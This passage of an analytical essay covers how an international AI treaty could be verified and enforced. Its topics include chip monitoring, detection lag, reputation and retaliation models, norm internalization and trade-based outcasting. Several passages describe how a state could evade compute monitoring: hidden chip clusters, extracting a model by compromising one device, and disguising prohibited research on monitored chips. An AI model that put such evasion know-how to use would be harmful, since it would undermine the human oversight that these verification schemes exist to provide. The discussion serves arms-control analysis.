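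None of these is ready to restrain a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that such a state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one monitoring device for existing chips in under two years, but thought most verification methods would need years of research. The most recent assessment, by Shih and colleagues in November 2026, still describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing testing. It also discusses how the two sides could develop tools that both would trust.

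Cryptography may ease the problem of secrecy. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that relies less on new mathematics. Network taps would record the work, and computers with no outside connection would check random samples of it.

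Inspectors would also need to check the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand. This would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), and a 0.1 per cent chance if there were only one.

### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them close to ready. An employee could report a secret project to inspectors through a confidential channel, limited to treaty breaches to protect trade secrets. Interviews with staff are also simple. National intelligence agencies will look for informants whatever the treaty says.

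These methods would work better if more people knew about the project and if those people were less loyal. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 members would then have an 87 per cent chance of being reported that year, compared with 18 per cent for a project with 20. A government can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Dai notes that South Africa kept twenty years of nuclear activity out of public view.

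*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might police research as well as training runs. For now, few people can advance the frontier, and they need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors could watch both the researchers and the computing power. If AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects could need fewer people, and fewer would know enough to report a breach.

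### How much time the other side has

Even a good detection system is useless if the detection lag is longer than the breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

A secret project begun at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. A project begun a year into the pause would therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one begun after two years in 5.7. A detection lag of ten months would be short enough for a project begun at the start but too long for one begun a year later. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4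 months even at the start.

Detection can deter a breach without being certain. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a state, cheating without being stopped is worth 3.2, and cheating but getting caught in time is worth 1.0. A state therefore gains nothing by cheating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the breakout time shrinks, the parties must spend more on monitoring to keep the chance that high. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months.

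These dates depend on invented payoffs, and the 32 per cent comes from assuming a small prize. If the prize were 200, as in the earlier calculation, and an undetected breach always brought a decisive lead, the chance of catching a violator in time would have to be at least 80 per cent. Gan also counts it as a decisive loss when the follower overtakes the paused leader, but in the model's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still build the most advanced AI first.

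### Would a violator have only hours?

Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about how quickly a violation would be detected. The tamper-resistant processors in their proposal would certify what each chip is doing almost as it happens. If one country broke the agreement, the other would soon know and could resume racing with its own chips. The violator would gain only a small head start, so its chance of winning would stay close to 50 per cent. To win before its rival could respond, it would have to do something decisive, perhaps within hours, which Aarne and Petrie, writing in April 2025, did not find particularly plausible.

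The argument is strong for large training runs on monitored chips, which usually take weeks or months. It also depends on the rival responding promptly. A prompt response is more likely here than in many arms control cases, because the rival would already have the chips it needed, but leaders would still have to believe the alarm and decide to act.

Chips without the processors would not raise an alarm, and Aarne and Petrie accept that some would remain outside the system. The damage these chips could do depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The last column shows how long a model of the same capability would take two years after signing, if better methods cut the computing it needs by a factor of six each year.

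| Hidden chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Same capability two years later (2.8 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 80 days |
| 100 | 79 years | 2 years |

Within two years, a cluster too small for satellites to pick out could go from useless to a serious concern. But matching the old limit would not put the violator ahead. Training with ten times the compute in the last column would take 80 days with 10,000 chips but more than two years with 1,000. The violator's best choice might be a site close to the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

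A secret project might also be much larger than any in the table. Discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, which concerns a proposed pause between the United States and China, mentions a median estimate for a secret project equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the same speed per chip, that many could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

Models that already exist are a bigger problem for the argument, because a violator can skip training. A finished model is a computer file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state might extract a powerful model from the monitored system by compromising a single device. The state could then use a small number of hidden chips to improve the model or use it for AI research.

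On chips that inspectors are watching, a state could also switch a finished model from serving customers to doing prohibited research. To raise an alarm within hours, the monitors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart expect that to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise what its chips are doing. They suggest strong security to keep models inside known data centres, and close monitoring of everything that runs there. An agreement that capped only new training would not require either.

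## Reputation and answering in kind

If monitors catch a government secretly training a prohibited model, the other party can respond without asking a court or the Security Council. It can stop meeting its own obligations under the treaty (reciprocity), and it can trust the violator less in later negotiations (reputation). Scholars who assume that states pursue only their own interests rely heavily on these two penalties to explain why states keep treaties.

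### The price of a broken promise

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) treats a reputation for keeping treaties as an asset, because other states will give more in return for a promise they believe. A breach makes a state's later promises less believable and therefore worth less.

How much a breach damages a state's reputation depends on what other states expected. In Guzman's model, they know roughly what a state gives up by complying. Suppose they expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it gives up no more than 10 units by doing so, and a state with a poor reputation to comply only if it gives up no more than 4. If complying means giving up 7, a state with a good reputation damages it by breaching, while a state with a poor reputation improves it by complying. If complying means giving up only 2, everybody expects compliance and learns nothing from it. For example,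 Iceland could not improve its reputation by promising not to invade Lesotho. If complying means giving up 15, everybody expects a breach, so the violator's reputation doesn't suffer.

Reputation therefore does little when the temptation to cheat is very strong. Guzman accepts this, and thinks other motives outweigh reputation more often in national security than in trade. But he argues that reputation still favours compliance in every decision, and can change the outcome when other considerations are fairly evenly balanced.

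### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that one breach makes all of a state's promises less believable. They imagine a teenager who has reliably done odd jobs for a neighbour but then fails to build a website. The neighbour will not let him teach programming, but will still trust him to look after the house and pets.

States can make the same distinction, because the difficulty of complying changes for different reasons under different treaties. A recession makes tariffs tempting but hardly affects a military alliance. Downs and Jones conclude that a breach should reduce trust only in agreements that face similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. The United States, for example, fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation judged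 it by how it treated that organisation.

On this view, reputation protects powerful states best. A government that breaks a valuable agreement with a major partner gives all its lesser partners reason to worry, while one that breaks a minor agreement with a weak state gives only similarly unimportant partners reason to do so.

Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen compliance in some fields. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each breach there does more damage, and a state that hopes for more trade deals will be more careful.

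A government that broke a limit on AI training because it thought it was about to win the race would be no less likely to repay its loans. But other states would have more reason to doubt its promises about military AI or cyberweapons, where the same rivalry would tempt it to cheat. The damage to its reputation might spread further if other states thought the government had valued the AI treaty highly, since Downs and Jones expect breaches of important security agreements to have wider effects than most other breaches.

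States sometimes punish a breach in an unrelated field, as when they imposed trade sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones do not count this as a loss of reputation. A government that distrusts a violator reduces cooperation where it would suffer most from another breach, but these governments chose a penalty that would hurt Iraq. Sanctions also need someone to organise them, whereas publicity alone may damage a reputation.

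### Two centuries of American promises

Chayes and Chayes used Robert Keohane's count of forty inconvenient American commitments to suggest that states seldom face a serious choice between interest and obligation. Keohane counted occasions when the United States was tempted to break a commitment, so the number does not show how often it did. He later discussed the research in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002), explaining that he had expected concern for reputation to produce fairly regular compliance. He found much concern with reputation, but he also found American leaders repeatedly designing policies to escape its constraints.

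In 1795, for example, the United States effectively ended its alliance with France by making a treaty with Britain, while denying in the text that it was doing so. In 1810 it seized West Florida from Spain and claimed the territory had been part of the Louisiana Purchase. In 1814 it promised in a peace treaty with Britain to restore the rights of Indian nations, but one of its negotiators dismissed the provision as "nominal", and it went unenforced.

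These leaders cared enough about reputation to disguise what they were doing, but not enough to keep the promise.

Keohane warns against generalising from such cases, since the United States kept many other commitments. He chose to study politically contested promises, which were the most likely to be broken. He admits that he never arrived at a general theory or satisfactory systematic evidence, and considers Simmons's work on currency restrictions the most convincing evidence that treaty commitments affect conduct. Later tests of the same data found a much smaller effect than Simmons had.

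The evidence from government borrowing is better. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of such borrowing and found support for the theory that lenders judge states by their record of repayment. But lenders can consult financial data and spread their money among many borrowers, while a government that trusts a rival with its security can't spread its risk in this way.

### When a breach looks like a threat

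A state may accept exclusion from future treaties to gain a military advantage. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that violating a security agreement has much worse consequences than that. Other states conclude that the violator is dangerous as well as unreliable. They may form alliances against it, build more weapons, or deny it informal help such as military bases and votes at the United Nations.

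Blandford borrows the idea of a focal point from game theory, where it means something people converge on without first agreeing to it. A treaty draws a public line, and a state that crosses it gives all the others the same warning at once. Blandford also cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to blame a rival's unwelcome acts on its character rather than its circumstances, so a violator cannot count on others to accept its excuses.

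It is hard to tell how much of the reaction is due to the breach itself. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion violated the United Nations Charter, but it would presumably have frightened both countries even if no rule had prohibited it. Blandford accepts that weapons and attacks are alarming in themselves, and argues only that breaking a commitment makes them more so.

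The argument may be stronger for AI. Without a treaty, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would look like ordinary business. If a treaty had set a cap of 10^26, the same run would suggest that its government was trying to get ahead in secret. But other states would have to react quickly, because a violator might need only months to build a decisive lead, while forming new alliances and developing new weapons can take years.

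### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

The best-known form of reciprocity is tit-for-tat. As Downs describes it, a state begins by cooperating and then copies the other state's last move. It punishes a breach at once but forgives quickly, because the violator can restore cooperation by complying again.

The weakness of tit-for-tat is that a state may misread what the other did. Suppose that two states follow it, and that after a year in which both complied, state B wrongly concludes that state A cheated:

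| Year | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies |
| 2 | Complies | Retaliates by mistake |
| 3 | Retaliates | Complies |
| 4 | Complies | Retaliates |

The two states keep taking turns cheating until one of them makes another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both cheating. Under the shallow treaty used earlier, each state received 3 a year when both complied, 5 when it cheated alone and 1 when both cheated. If a state that complies alone receives 0, taking turns gives each an average of 2.5. If random mistakes keep occurring occasionally, the two eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of complying and cheating, and average only 2.25. Rarer mistakes take longer to produce this average but don't change it.

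A state can limit the damage by ignoring some apparent breaches, but if it ignores too many, cheating becomes worthwhile. With the discount factor at 0.95, a state can ignore up to about 30 per cent of apparent breaches under the shallow treaty and still deter cheating. Under the deeper treaty, where cheating alone brings 14 and joint compliance brings 5, it can ignore far fewer, only about 5 per cent if a state loses 5 by complying alone. The managerial school's advice to ask for an explanation first is therefore especially useful under a deep treaty, as long as the answer comes before the violator gains a lasting advantage.

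### Why missiles are easier than clean air

Tit-for-tat suits a two-party arms treaty because each state can aim its response at the other. If one state builds prohibited missiles, the other can build them too, which reduces the violator's advantage and protects the responder.

A treaty protecting a shared good, such as clean air, offers no such response. As with overfishing, answering in kind would harm every country that kept the rules, including the one retaliating. The members also can't stop a violator from breathing the cleaner air that the others produce. Downs adds that each state has less reason to punish as membership grows, since it can leave punishment to others. He does see one way governments might respond in kind, by policing their own industries less strictly if another member kept breaking the rules.

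Some treaties offer even less scope for answering a breach in kind. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008) makes this point about the treaty that created the court. A government gains nothing by sheltering a suspected war criminal in response to another government doing the same.

### The ends of two nuclear treaties

Reciprocity failed to save the INF Treaty on land-based missiles, even though the treaty had in practice only two sides by the time it ended. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 because of Russia's 9M729 missile, and Russia suspended its own in response. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

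Withdrawal let the United States build such missiles again. But it was a weak punishment for Russian leaders, who had long resented the treaty and kept the 9M729. American officials also had another reason to leave, because China was free to build missiles that the treaty prohibited the United States from building.

The United States responded in a more limited way to Russia's suspension of New START. That treaty, in force since 2011, allowed the two countries 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended its cooperation with inspections and exchanges of data. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began withholding similar information about its own forces, but did not abandon the limits.

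The United States stopped carrying out only the part of the treaty that Russia had stopped carrying out, and so avoided turning a dispute over inspections into a race to deploy warheads. But its response did not restore inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. The week after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

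Lavrov's offer was a form of tit-for-tat without a treaty or inspectors. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors used to check. Each government would therefore have weaker evidence of the other's restraint, and false alarms would be more likely.

### Resuming training as a penalty

If one of two rivals broke a limit on AI, the other could respond quickly by resuming training on chips it already had. But a false alarm could also start a cycle of retaliation. In the earlier example of a disputed training run, one government counted 8.5 × 10^25 operations and the other counted 14 × 10^25. If the second government responded with a run that both sides would count as 14 × 10^25, the first would see it as an unprovoked breach.

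Retaliation would also be hard to undo. A state can return to the cap the next year, but it will still have the model it trained while above it. It could delete the model, though its rival would have trouble confirming that no copy remained.

Retaliation is harder still to justify if the main danger is an unsafe system that could harm both countries. AI safety then resembles clean air more than missiles, because a state that resumes training adds to a danger that it shares. A simple calculation shows when this would make the threat hard to believe. Let winning the race be worth 100, and suppose that:

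- each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both hold back or both race
- a state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of winning
- the chance of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 10 per cent if one does and 25 per cent if both do

Cheating without a response raises a state's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, which is worth 40, and adds 10 points of danger. Retaliation also gains the injured state 40 points, but it adds 15 points of danger. What each state does depends on how much it thinks a catastrophe would cost:

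| Cost of a catastrophe | Would the injured state resume training? | Would the other state cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 267 | Yes | No, because it would face more danger without a better chance of winning |
| Between 267 and 400 | No | Yes |
| Above 400 | No | No, because the danger outweighs the lead |

In the middle range, both states are too frightened to retaliate but not frightened enough to refrain from cheating. This range exists because the second racer adds more danger than the first, as might happen if close competition led both to neglect safety. If the second racer added only 5 points, retaliation would be worthwhile up to a cost of 800 and the middle range would disappear.

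The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the harm from a catastrophe at 300 and its rival puts it at 200, the more worried government will not retaliate, and a rival that knows this can cheat safely. A government that often speaks about the risk of extinction may therefore struggle to make its threat to resume training credible.

The injured state might still retaliate to protect its reputation for toughness, which Guzman distinguishes from a reputation for compliance. A government that lets one breach pass may invite others. But this reason to retaliate is weaker if the first breach could decide the AI race. The injured state could also choose a penalty that does not involve training a dangerous system.

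### When winning seems to make trust unnecessary

Reputation is valuable to a state only if it will need other states' cooperation later. Leaders who expect a decisive lead in AI may think they won't need it. On Guzman's account, complying would then mean giving up so much that everyone would expect a breach, and the violator would lose little reputation by committing one. States that foresaw this might refuse to sign, but the temptation to breach could also grow after signing.

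The earlier calculation of when cheating is worthwhile can include a loss of reputation. In that calculation, complying was worth 60, and a violator that failed to gain a decisive lead faced permanent punishment. Suppose such a violator also loses 20 in reputation, a third of the value of complying. If a decisive lead is worth 200, cheating becomes worthwhile when the chance of gaining one exceeds 28 per cent, instead of 20. If the lead is worth 1,000, the threshold rises only from about 4 to 6 per cent.

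Even these figures may overstate the effect of reputation. Blandford quotes an earlier list by Guzman of what determines reputational damage, including how clear the commitment was and how many states know of the breach. Both factors would limit the damage from a secret training run under a vague definition. The leaders who ordered it might also leave office before their country suffered the full damage. Rachel Brewster, another legal scholar whom Blandford discusses, argues that a government bears only part of the reputational harm from its breaches and that its successor can often repair the damage.

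Reputation should work better for incident notices, because a government gives up little by sending one and the two governments will need each other's warnings again. Keeping such a promise for years would show that a government was reliable in small matters. But by Guzman's reasoning, it would reveal little about what the same government would do under a halt that required it to give up a chance of winning the race.

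## How rules become a state's own habits and law

Fear of retaliation or a damaged reputation can deter a government from cheating, but the government may still want to cheat. According to a third theory, what a government wants can also change. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer, set out this theory in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), a review of *The New Sovereignty* and another book. Koh agreed with Chayes and Chayes that argument between governments helps, but thought they had neglected what happens inside each state.

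Koh's process begins with an interaction, in which a government, company, campaign group or private person challenges a state over a rule, for example by suing it or lobbying its legislature. A court, ministry or parliament then has to interpret the rule. In the last step, internalization, the rule becomes part of the state's own law, routines and sense of what is right. Hakimi, a later legal scholar, summarises the theory as one of habit, in which legal process accustoms states to complying.

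### The fight over the ABM Treaty

Koh's examples include a dispute over the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based in space. In October 1985 President Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences that used new physical principles, such as lasers. The treaty described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the ban on space-based systems therefore covered only those devices, and that a separate agreed statement merely required the two sides to discuss limits on newer ones. Opponents replied that the word "currently" showed the definition could include later inventions.

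Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, and John Rhinelander, their lawyer, rejected the new reading, and allied governments complained. Chayes and Chayes wrote a law review article against it. Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz offered a compromise. He said the broad reading was legally correct, but the missile defence programme would keep to the narrow one.

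The Senate then did much of the interpreting. Sam Nunn, who chaired its Armed Services Committee, studied the secret negotiating record and what officials had told senators in 1972. In three speeches in March 1987, he concluded that the administration was wrong.

That December, Congress in effect barred spending on tests that the narrow reading prohibited. The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988 on the condition that presidents interpret it as the administration and the Senate had understood it at the time. Pentagon lawyers routinely applied the narrow reading when they checked each planned test. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading.

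Americans who cared about the treaty made their own government keep to one reading of it. Neither enforcement theory nor managerial theory describes this well, because the Soviet Union could not have forced the change and the two governments did not settle the unclear term together.

But it is less clear that anybody's preferences changed. Reagan's officials never accepted that the narrow reading was correct. The formal reversal came from a new president, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the case for a vast missile shield had weakened. An enforcement scholar could also count the loss of funds as a penalty, imposed by Congress rather than a foreign power. A critic on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, complains that Koh argues from examples such as this one and never explains how officials acquire the habit of complying.

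In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. Bush used the treaty's withdrawal clause and did not revive Sofaer's argument for a broader reading, so the narrow reading had apparently lasted even though the government no longer wanted to keep the treaty.

### How a norm spreads between states

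Koh's theory concerns what happens inside a state. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe how a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour, moves from one state to the next. They divide its life into three stages, each with its own motives:

1. In emergence, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments, usually out of sympathy or conviction.
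2. In a cascade, other governments follow because they want approval and a good standing, even if few of their own citizens have asked for the change.
3. In internalization, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it. Few people now argue about whether women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm cascade typically begins once about a third of the world's states, including those that matter most to the norm, have accepted it. Their example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

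The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A norm can spread widely without the strongest military powers adopting it, and governments that have followed it for years may drop it when they feel threatened.

*Finnemore and Sikkink*, reading notes on adambrown.info, criticizes Finnemore and Sikkink's article as circular. The article argues that slavery depended on a belief that it was acceptable, but the main evidence for the belief is that people kept slaves. To avoid this, a researcher needs evidence of the norm other than the conduct it is meant to explain, such as what officials told each other in private.

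Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, in *How to Influence States* (2004), distinguish two ways a government can adopt a norm without being forced. Through persuasion, officials become convinced the norm is right. Through acculturation, they copy the states around them to fit in, whether or not they agree with the norm. A government can fit in by creating a ministry or signing a treaty, so acculturation often changes institutions long before it changes conduct.

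AI safety institutes may have spread because governments imitated one another to win approval. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada soon had their own, and China set up a counterpart in early 2025, though no treaty required any of them to. But in June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name and redirected it towards standards and innovation. A government can quickly drop a practice it copied when its leaders no longer care about the approval it brought.

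### Evidence from human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a good test of the theory because the other explanations barely apply to them. A government has little to gain by mistreating its own citizens in response to another government's abuses. *The Power of Human Rights*, by Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, lists among the main treaties two general covenants, in force since 1976, and the Convention Against Torture, in force since 1987.

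The best-known early test of the theory found little support for it. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway adjusted for factors such as wealth and war, ratification was often associated with a worse record than expected. Hathaway suggested that governments may ratify to relieve pressure for real change, since joining earns praise and few people check what governments do afterward.

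These are associations, and selection can distort them in either direction. The measurements may also be misleading. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors such as Amnesty International have looked harder over time and counted more acts as abuse, so a country whose behavior hasn't changed gets a worse score. When Fariss adjusted for this, ratifying the torture convention was associated with less abuse, not more.

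Later researchers asked where treaties help, a question that better matches what Koh's theory predicts. Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that ratification helped more in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens belonged to more international campaign groups. In full autocracies it had no effect or was associated with more abuse. Simmons, who started the debate over currency restrictions, reported in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that the torture convention improved conduct mainly in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship. People there have a reason to use a treaty against their government and some chance of winning.

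Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) finds that joining the covenant on civil and political rights improved respect for freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but not protection from torture, killing and disappearance. Lupu argues that this is because courts need evidence. The publisher of a banned newspaper can show a judge the order that closed it, but a prisoner tortured in a cell may have no witness except the torturers. A domestic court would face the same problem with a prohibited training run on a military network.

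Together, these studies support a narrower version of the theory, in which treaties can change a state from within if citizens can organise, judges are independent and somebody can prove a breach. Hoffman's team pooled the evidence and found that human rights treaties had no average effect. That finding also fits this version, because an average can hide gains in some countries and none in others.

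### Closed ministries

Missile defence shows how much the theory depends on open politics. The ABM Treaty bound both superpowers, but the Soviet Union had no equivalent of Nunn to read the negotiating record aloud in parliament, and no independent press to report it. Soviet leaders approved the Krasnoyarsk radar knowing it would break the treaty. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a starker case. Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists who could have known about the ban, yet the programme continued in secret for years.

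Internalization is also hard to refute. A supporter can say that a state that complies has absorbed the rule and that one that does not is still absorbing it. Koh sets no deadline after which a critic could say the process had failed. The human rights studies make the theory testable by specifying the conditions under which a treaty should work, but those conditions are mostly missing from secret defence programmes. This is true in the United States as well as China, because American courts usually defer to the government on classified military matters.

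### From a promise to a law

Some domestic laws on AI resemble promises that companies or governments first made abroad. At Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, signed sixteen months later, requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also requires them to explain how they take account of international standards. A company that signed voluntarily in Seoul can no longer freely abandon that commitment in California, which is the kind of legal internalization that Koh had in mind. However, such a state law restrains companies and would not stop a secret federal programme.

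A treaty can require its members to make its prohibitions part of their own criminal law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires this of every member, so an engineer who helps with a breach risks prison at home. A similar clause in an AI treaty would give employees and company lawyers a personal reason to refuse to take part in a breach. It would have less effect in a country whose government controls the prosecutors.

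Scientists can persuade another state to accept a rule when lawyers cannot. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista partly credits the contacts between scientists. Downs and colleagues would point out that neither side could have built a working nationwide defence at the time.

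The closest counterpart today is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such meetings can persuade respected advisers on both sides, but the signatories don't control any armies or data centres. The wording also allows a company to use AI to build better AI if a person approves, which leading companies were already doing by 2026.

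### What the presidents put in writing

Four statements by Washington, Beijing or both show how far the norm of human control has been turned into text:

| Date | Commitment | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Summaries from both governments |
| December 2024 | AI should not compromise human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | A US statute |
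| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Announcements from both governments |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | None published, only a US official's account |

Biden and Xi made a nuclear commitment when they met in Lima, Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states the commitment in one sentence, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024).

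Five weeks later Biden signed the American statute, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It declares a policy that AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". Although the statute followed the Lima statement, its causes were mostly domestic. The campaign group Encode, in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, credits its own coalition and three members of Congress, including Senator Ed Markey. The Pentagon had also promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so the Lima statement was shallow for the United States, meaning that it required little change in policy.

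The September 2026 announcements covered less sensitive matters. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel seventh and gives November as the date of the next exchange. The list does not mention military uses of AI, although The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had called for human control at the White House two days earlier.

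The Shenzhen agreement of November 2026 would go furthest, since it covers more than nuclear weapons, but the public has only Bessent's description of it. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told an interviewer humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major military actions" and later of a "major military operation". The first promise is broader, because a drone that picks its own target has made a military decision without launching a major operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no promise about military decisions, only Xi's call to keep AI under human control. A Chinese government expert committee had used almost the same phrase in ethical guidelines in 2021. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military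 AI* (2026).

The lack of a text matters a great deal on Koh's theory. Nunn could challenge Sofaer because the treaty had a written text and the Senate had a record of what officials had said about it. If a future American or Chinese official wants to let AI order a strike, nobody in that official's country can yet cite a text of the Shenzhen agreement to show that it forbids this.

### Habits against the clock

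The reinterpretation dispute took eight years to settle, over a treaty that was already in force. California took sixteen months, which is still a long time in AI. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, they will reduce it about elevenfold in sixteen months. Making a rule habitual also takes longer than passing a law, because officials need years of practice before they follow a rule without weighing it again.

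States are most likely to internalize a rule in time when it matches an existing habit. Nuclear forces have always relied on people to authorise and carry out a launch, so a promise to keep people in those roles protects an existing routine. No such routine supports a cap on AI training, and many engineers and officials take pride in building the most capable system they can.

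## Shutting violators out of the benefits

An AI treaty would have to hold for years before its rules became habits. Until then, states can give one another a more immediate reason to comply by withholding something a violator wants. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes this method in reply to critics who argue that international law is not real law because it has no police.

Hathaway and Shapiro accept that law needs enforcement, but argue that people outside the legal system can enforce it without using force. Medieval Iceland had no police, so when its assembly, the Allthing, made someone an outlaw, other Icelanders carried out the sentence, mainly by denying the outlaw the benefits of living among them. Hathaway and Shapiro call this outcasting and think most treaties rely on it. Under the postal treaties, for example, members could stop exchanging mail with a country that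 refused to let foreign mail pass through.

The simplest way to shut out a violator is to respond in kind, by withholding the same benefit it denied others. States can also withhold a different benefit, which helps when responding in kind would make no sense. If a state tortures its citizens, for example, European governments can expel it from the Council of Europe and cut it off from the ties that come with membership.

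Hathaway and Shapiro offer no checklist for success, but their cases suggest four conditions:

1. The violator values the benefit and cannot easily replace it.
2. The other states can stop providing it.
3. They control the supply, so nobody else will step in.
4. Denying it costs them little.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Nobody can deny a country the protection of the ozone layer, so the drafters of the Montreal Protocol made trade the benefit that members could withhold. *Article 4*, which UNEP publishes in its original and amended forms, required every member to ban imports of CFCs and related chemicals from non-members starting in 1990. The original text barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members starting in 1993, and an amendment extended this ban to all members. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators,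 and stop importing those products from non-members.

A country that stayed out and made no CFCs would therefore lose its suppliers, and one that exported refrigerators would lose customers. The ban met the four conditions well. Industry needed the chemicals, customs officers could stop shipments, and companies in member states made most of the world's supply. Members gave up little by ending trade in chemicals they were already phasing out. The ban also protected their companies from competitors that might have moved production to a country outside the treaty.

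The trade ban was a weaker threat against large countries that could make CFCs themselves. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to help developing countries with their costs. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, but this aid and the arrival of substitutes make it hard to say how much the trade ban contributed.

A country that followed the rules without joining the treaty could be exempt from the ban. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* belongs to a group of rulings on such countries, including one on Colombia.

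Parties that break the protocol face separate penalties. Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a party that cannot stop making a chemical by its deadline may not export used or recycled stocks of it except for destruction. The parties can also suspend a violator's trading rights, but they did not do this to China over CFC-11.

### Retaliation at the WTO

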